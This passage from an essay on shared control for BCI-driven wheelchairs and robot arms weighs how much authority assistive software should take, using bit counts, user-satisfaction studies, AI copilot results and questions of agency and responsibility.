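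The other 346 bits mostly describe how to get along the corridor without hitting anything. The chair can work these out from the wall positions its laser scanner measures, without knowing what the user wants. A slow interface therefore forces the user to give up the details of steering, but it doesn't require the chair to guess the user's wishes. A designer who makes it guess does so to save the user's time.

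### What the guess costs

The table of action probabilities that Perrin and colleagues wrote for their robot makes this saving measurable. If the robot's five actions were equally likely, the user would have to supply 2.3 bits (log₂5) to pick one. A yes-or-no answer that the interface reads correctly 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits, so the user would need more than eight such answers on average to choose reliably. Perrin and colleagues programmed the 80% rate into their test with recorded EEG; it is not a measured accuracy.

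In a corridor, where forward alone has a probability of 80%, the uncertainty that remains is

H = −Σ p·log₂p ≈ 1.0 bit,

so the chair's expectation has settled the other 1.3 bits before the user answers anything. At a four-way crossing 2.1 bits remain, and the expectation has settled only 0.2. The robot therefore takes most of the decision where the designers thought the answer was obvious.

The expectation reduces the input needed to express the usual wish and increases it for any other. An action with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to express. For a corridor, the table below gives this number of bits and the number of answers the robot's rules would require. It assumes that the robot asks before acting, proposes the most probable action each time and acts once one action leads by 50 percentage points. It also assumes that the software allows for a 20% error rate in reading answers,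 although it reads every answer correctly in these dialogues.

| What the user wants | Probability in a corridor | Bits needed | Answers needed | Answers needed if all five actions were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 80% | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| U-turn | 12% | 3.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Stop | 6% | 4.1 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | 1% | 6.6 | 10 | 3 |
| Left | 1% | 6.6 | 10 | 4 |

The expectation cuts the average number of answers from 4.0 to 1.6 if the user's wishes match the table, but raises it from 3.6 to 5.6 if the user is equally likely to want any of the five actions. A user who wants to turn right, perhaps through a door that the scanner has missed, has to reject eight proposals and accept two. The interface would read all ten answers correctly only about 11% of the time, and any misreading lengthens the dialogue or ends it with the wrong action.

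A single rejection also has less effect when the chair assigns a high probability to an action. After one rejection, the probability of moving forward falls from 80% to 50%, but forward is still the most probable action, so the chair proposes it again.

The designs can be compared by the odds the user has to overcome. In Perrin's corridor, forward starts 80 times as probable as a right turn. In the corridor example for the filter by Vanacker and colleagues, forward was 18 times as probable as turning round to the left. The filter can still give the machine more authority, because it starts afresh every half second. The user must overcome the whole factor of 18 in one reading, and the filter can block the same wish indefinitely if no single reading is strong enough. Perrin's robot adds up the answers, and each correct one changes the odds by a factor of 4, so the user can overcome odds of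 80 to 1 with four more correct answers than misread ones.

### Spending the bits on goals, vetoes or headings

Choosing one of the Singapore chair's nine options takes 3.2 bits, and if the user picks a destination, no further input is needed until the chair arrives. The software treats all destinations equally, so choosing an unusual one takes no more input than choosing a common one. The user gives up control of the route, and the helper who lays the paths decides which destinations are available.

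The same choice arises with implants. *NI-ACT* (2026), which presents a system for controlling a robot's movements from neural activity, contrasts two earlier approaches. Decoding movement keeps the user in charge at every step, but the user must make every correction through the neural signal, and decoding errors build up. Decoding a goal avoids this by reducing the signal to a label, such as an object or a direction, but loses any other information the signal carried.

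A veto requires little information from the user when the machine is usually right. If the user objects to one proposal in 20, each answer needs to convey only 0.29 bits on average, compared with 2.3 bits for choosing among five actions. But the detector must be accurate. If it reads 80% of answers correctly and one proposal in 20 is wrong, only 17% of the objections it reports are real. The software can stop the chair at every reported objection, usually needlessly, or wait for a second one while the chair keeps moving.

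REACT, the system by Loke and colleagues, uses no bits on goals because it doesn't predict where the user is going. The user supplies every turn, and the machine's authority is the difference between the commanded movement and the executed one, which the researchers measured. Even without assistance, the chair's hardware and software changed the heading by 6 degrees on average and the strength of the command by 11%. LUCI alone and REACT both generally increased these differences. REACT changed the heading slightly more than LUCI alone did, and the two reduced the strength of commands by similar amounts.

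Some evidence suggests that software that estimates the user's goal helps most when the interface is worst. Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation*, had software estimate where the user of a remote robot was heading. The software's own commands received more weight as its confidence in the estimate increased. Collisions fell significantly in every experiment. With human participants, routes also became shorter, especially when the input was more discrete and noisy. But the input only imitated a brain interface, and the participants were not riding on the robot.

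### What users prefer

Robotics papers often state that users want to keep control. Argall writes in *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots* that they "overwhelmingly prefer to cede only a minimum amount of control authority". The support for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Argall makes the same claim in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, citing only a 2007 review of why people use or abandon arm prostheses and a 2001 article on a robotic wheelchair.

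Findings about prostheses may not hold for wheelchairs. The same paper by Argall reports rejection rates from 6% to 100% and notes that people won't wear a prosthesis that is heavy or fits badly, however well it responds. Someone who stops using a prosthesis may also manage with the other arm, while a person with a C4 injury who gives up a powered chair can't get around without help.

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, provides more direct evidence, although the evidence comes from a robot arm rather than a wheelchair. Ten people with neck injuries between C3 and C7 used the arm over three weeks to fetch objects from two shelves. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an automatic or a manual mode. In automatic mode, the user clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. In manual mode, the user directed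 each movement and rotation of the gripper.

The automatic group was faster and needed fewer clicks. On a questionnaire about how a device affects the user's life, scored from −3 to +3, the groups rated the arm as follows.

| Mode | Competence | Adaptability | Self-esteem | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 1.97 | 2.13 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Manual | 2.18 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 2.19 |

The manual group's mean was 0.19 higher, but the standard deviation in the automatic group was 0.67, and Kim and colleagues report no significance test of the difference. The automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. No participant used both modes, so none could compare them. In the table, a clear gain in speed brought no clear gain in satisfaction.

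In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the correlation was only −0.30. Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. The groups were very small, but if the result holds, a wrong guess by a chair will annoy its user more than an equally serious mistake of their own. In interviews, participants said that they could benefit from the automation and that they liked being in charge.

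The REACT drivers' comfort ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest that comfort is a poor guide to safety. The younger joystick driver rated unassisted driving 2 or 3 and REACT 6 or 7. The sip-and-puff driver rated every condition 6 or 7, including the unassisted drives on which he had 16 safety incidents. Both told the researchers that they had come to understand the assistance better over the visits and were starting to change their driving to use it, so a preference recorded on the first day may not last.

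Users can also set the balance themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four with spinal cord injury, adjust how much a robot arm helped instead of having software calculate the best amount, and all 17 settled on a level.

### AI copilots

The most widely reported recent case of machine help for a BCI is a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and announced in UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). An earlier preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), describes the system.

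Three healthy people and one man whose legs were paralyzed by an injury at mid-chest level used EEG to move a cursor to one of eight targets. The man tried to move his left leg to go left, his right leg to go right and both legs to go up, and stayed still to go down. Before the copilot was added, he reached a median of 88% of the targets, taking about 10 seconds each.

The cursor copilot was a program trained on simulated decoder output to push the cursor towards one of the possible targets. A second copilot worked a robot arm, using a camera to find blocks and the crosses that marked where to put them. The arm grasped a block when it came close to one and released it near a cross.

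According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the cursor copilot raised the rate of reaching targets 2.1-fold for the healthy participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed man. The preprint's summary gives a gain of up to 4.3-fold. The arm task was to move four blocks to four places. The man could not complete it without the copilot, but succeeded 93% of the time with it.

Neither the review nor the preprint's summary reports how often the copilots pursued a wrong goal. That rate can't be worked out from the 93% either, because a user may have corrected a wrong grasp and still finished the task, and a failure may have come from the decoder.

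The eight targets were equally likely, so the 3 bits needed to pick one still had to come from the user's EEG. The copilot mainly saved the user the effort of steering accurately. In a home, some destinations are far more common than others. A wheelchair copilot that learned this would start to behave like Perrin's table, taking the user to the kitchen quickly but making it harder to stop at a place by the window where the user has never stopped before.

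The preprint by Lee and colleagues allows for tasks without a definite goal, such as drawing freely with a cursor, by having the system work as an ordinary BCI with no help. A wheelchair would need a way to recognise that situation, and someone who wants to stop in the middle of a corridor looks much like someone whose signal the decoder has lost. The man's fourth command would also be a problem, because if staying still means "down", the chair can't also use rest as the signal for its default.

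### Agency and responsibility

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action. The wheelchair tests in earlier sections measured success, workload and comfort, and a driver can score well on all three without feeling that they are driving the chair. So the evidence on agency in these chairs is indirect.

*A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024) gives a reason to think that a machine's help need not weaken its user's agency. People usually control their higher-level aims deliberately and leave the details to automatic processes. Someone who walks to the door does not choose each muscle movement, but still feels that they walked. A chair that steers around a table for its user could fit the same pattern.

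The comparison is weaker when the software changes the direction the user chose. Vanacker and colleagues' filter obstructed one volunteer's turn in a corridor when he didn't know the filter was on. A decoding error and an override by the filter would have looked the same to him. A user who can't tell these apart doesn't know whether to concentrate harder or give up, and can't learn from the failure. The tablet in the REACT study removes some of this doubt by showing the direction in which the software is sending the chair.

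Responsibility for an accident can also be hard to assign. A chair can record the user's command alongside the one it executes, as Loke and colleagues' chair did. If REACT turns a chair 48 degrees and the chair clips a bystander, the record would show that the driver had asked to go straight.

A record of consent is much less informative. Suppose that Perrin's robot proposes a right turn at a four-way crossing, detects no error signal and eventually turns. Before the proposal, the right turn had a probability of 28% in the table. With the error rates that the researchers assumed, a single reading of "no error" raises the probability that the user wanted the turn to only 57%. In the other 43% of cases, the user objected and the detector missed it. A user who had looked away would leave the same record. It would be wrong to hold someone responsible for a turn on that evidence, and a design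 that treats silence as consent will produce many such records.

### The case for giving the machine more

Many people currently cannot move about on their own, so they have no control to lose to the machine. Argall's wheelchair paper cites a survey of 65 clinicians in the United States, who found that between 10% and 40% of people could be prescribed neither a manual nor a powered wheelchair and depended on a caretaker to move about. It also cites an estimate that 1.4 to 2.1 million people would benefit from a smart wheelchair at least some of the time. According to Loke and colleagues, people with the most severe disabilities are often excluded for safety reasons, though they arguably stand to gain the most from moving independently. Vanacker and colleagues point out that losing mobility often harms a person's independence, social life and self-esteem. For these people, a chair that makes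 many of the decisions may be the only alternative to waiting for a caretaker, who would also make many of them.

The safety evidence supports the same conclusion. Most powered-wheelchair accidents are tips, falls or collisions, and a driver with a slow interface often can't react in time, even with good judgement. The sip-and-puff driver's safety incidents fell from 16 to 3 with REACT.

Argall notes that people with physical impairments might accept less precise control in return for a less tiring interface. RobChair's drivers gave 10 commands instead of 73 when the chair stopped requiring one after every round of flashes, and they rated the mental demand lower. Drivers who have to concentrate on getting down a corridor have less attention left to notice that the chair has gone wrong.

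### The case against

Critics reply that the argument from access supports some kinds of help and not others. A person refused a chair because they might drive off a kerb needs protection from kerbs, not software that chooses their destination. REACT shows that a chair can provide that protection without taking over the choice. This reply is convincing for people who can still give a direction, but much weaker for someone like the second man in Tonin's study, who never completed the turn to the doorway even with obstacle avoidance.

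Safety can also be a reason to give the machine less authority. Software that blends its own movements with the user's can stall or behave unpredictably when the user's intent is ambiguous, according to earlier work that Loke and colleagues cite. Intent is usually ambiguous when it comes through a low-bandwidth interface. Sensors also miss stairs and low furniture that a user may see. If the chair has nearly all the authority when this happens, the user has to warn it through the same interface whose limits justified giving it that authority, and the software may discount the warning as improbable.

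Argall adds that users are often dissatisfied when a machine takes over more than it needs to, and that people who dislike an assistive device stop using it. A design that reduces collisions in a laboratory has no safety benefit once its user abandons it. The younger joystick driver in the REACT study, for example, did not expect to use the highest level of assistance as often in his own surroundings.

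Fatigue doesn't always justify more automation. A user who rests while the chair drives must still watch for mistakes, and objecting to an improbable plan is hard work, as the ten answers for a right turn suggest. Perrin and colleagues considered letting the user switch between the dialogue and ordinary steering depending on the situation, but noted that this might need an additional signal from the user. A person who can make only one reliable signal has to use it to drive, to object and to choose how much help to have.
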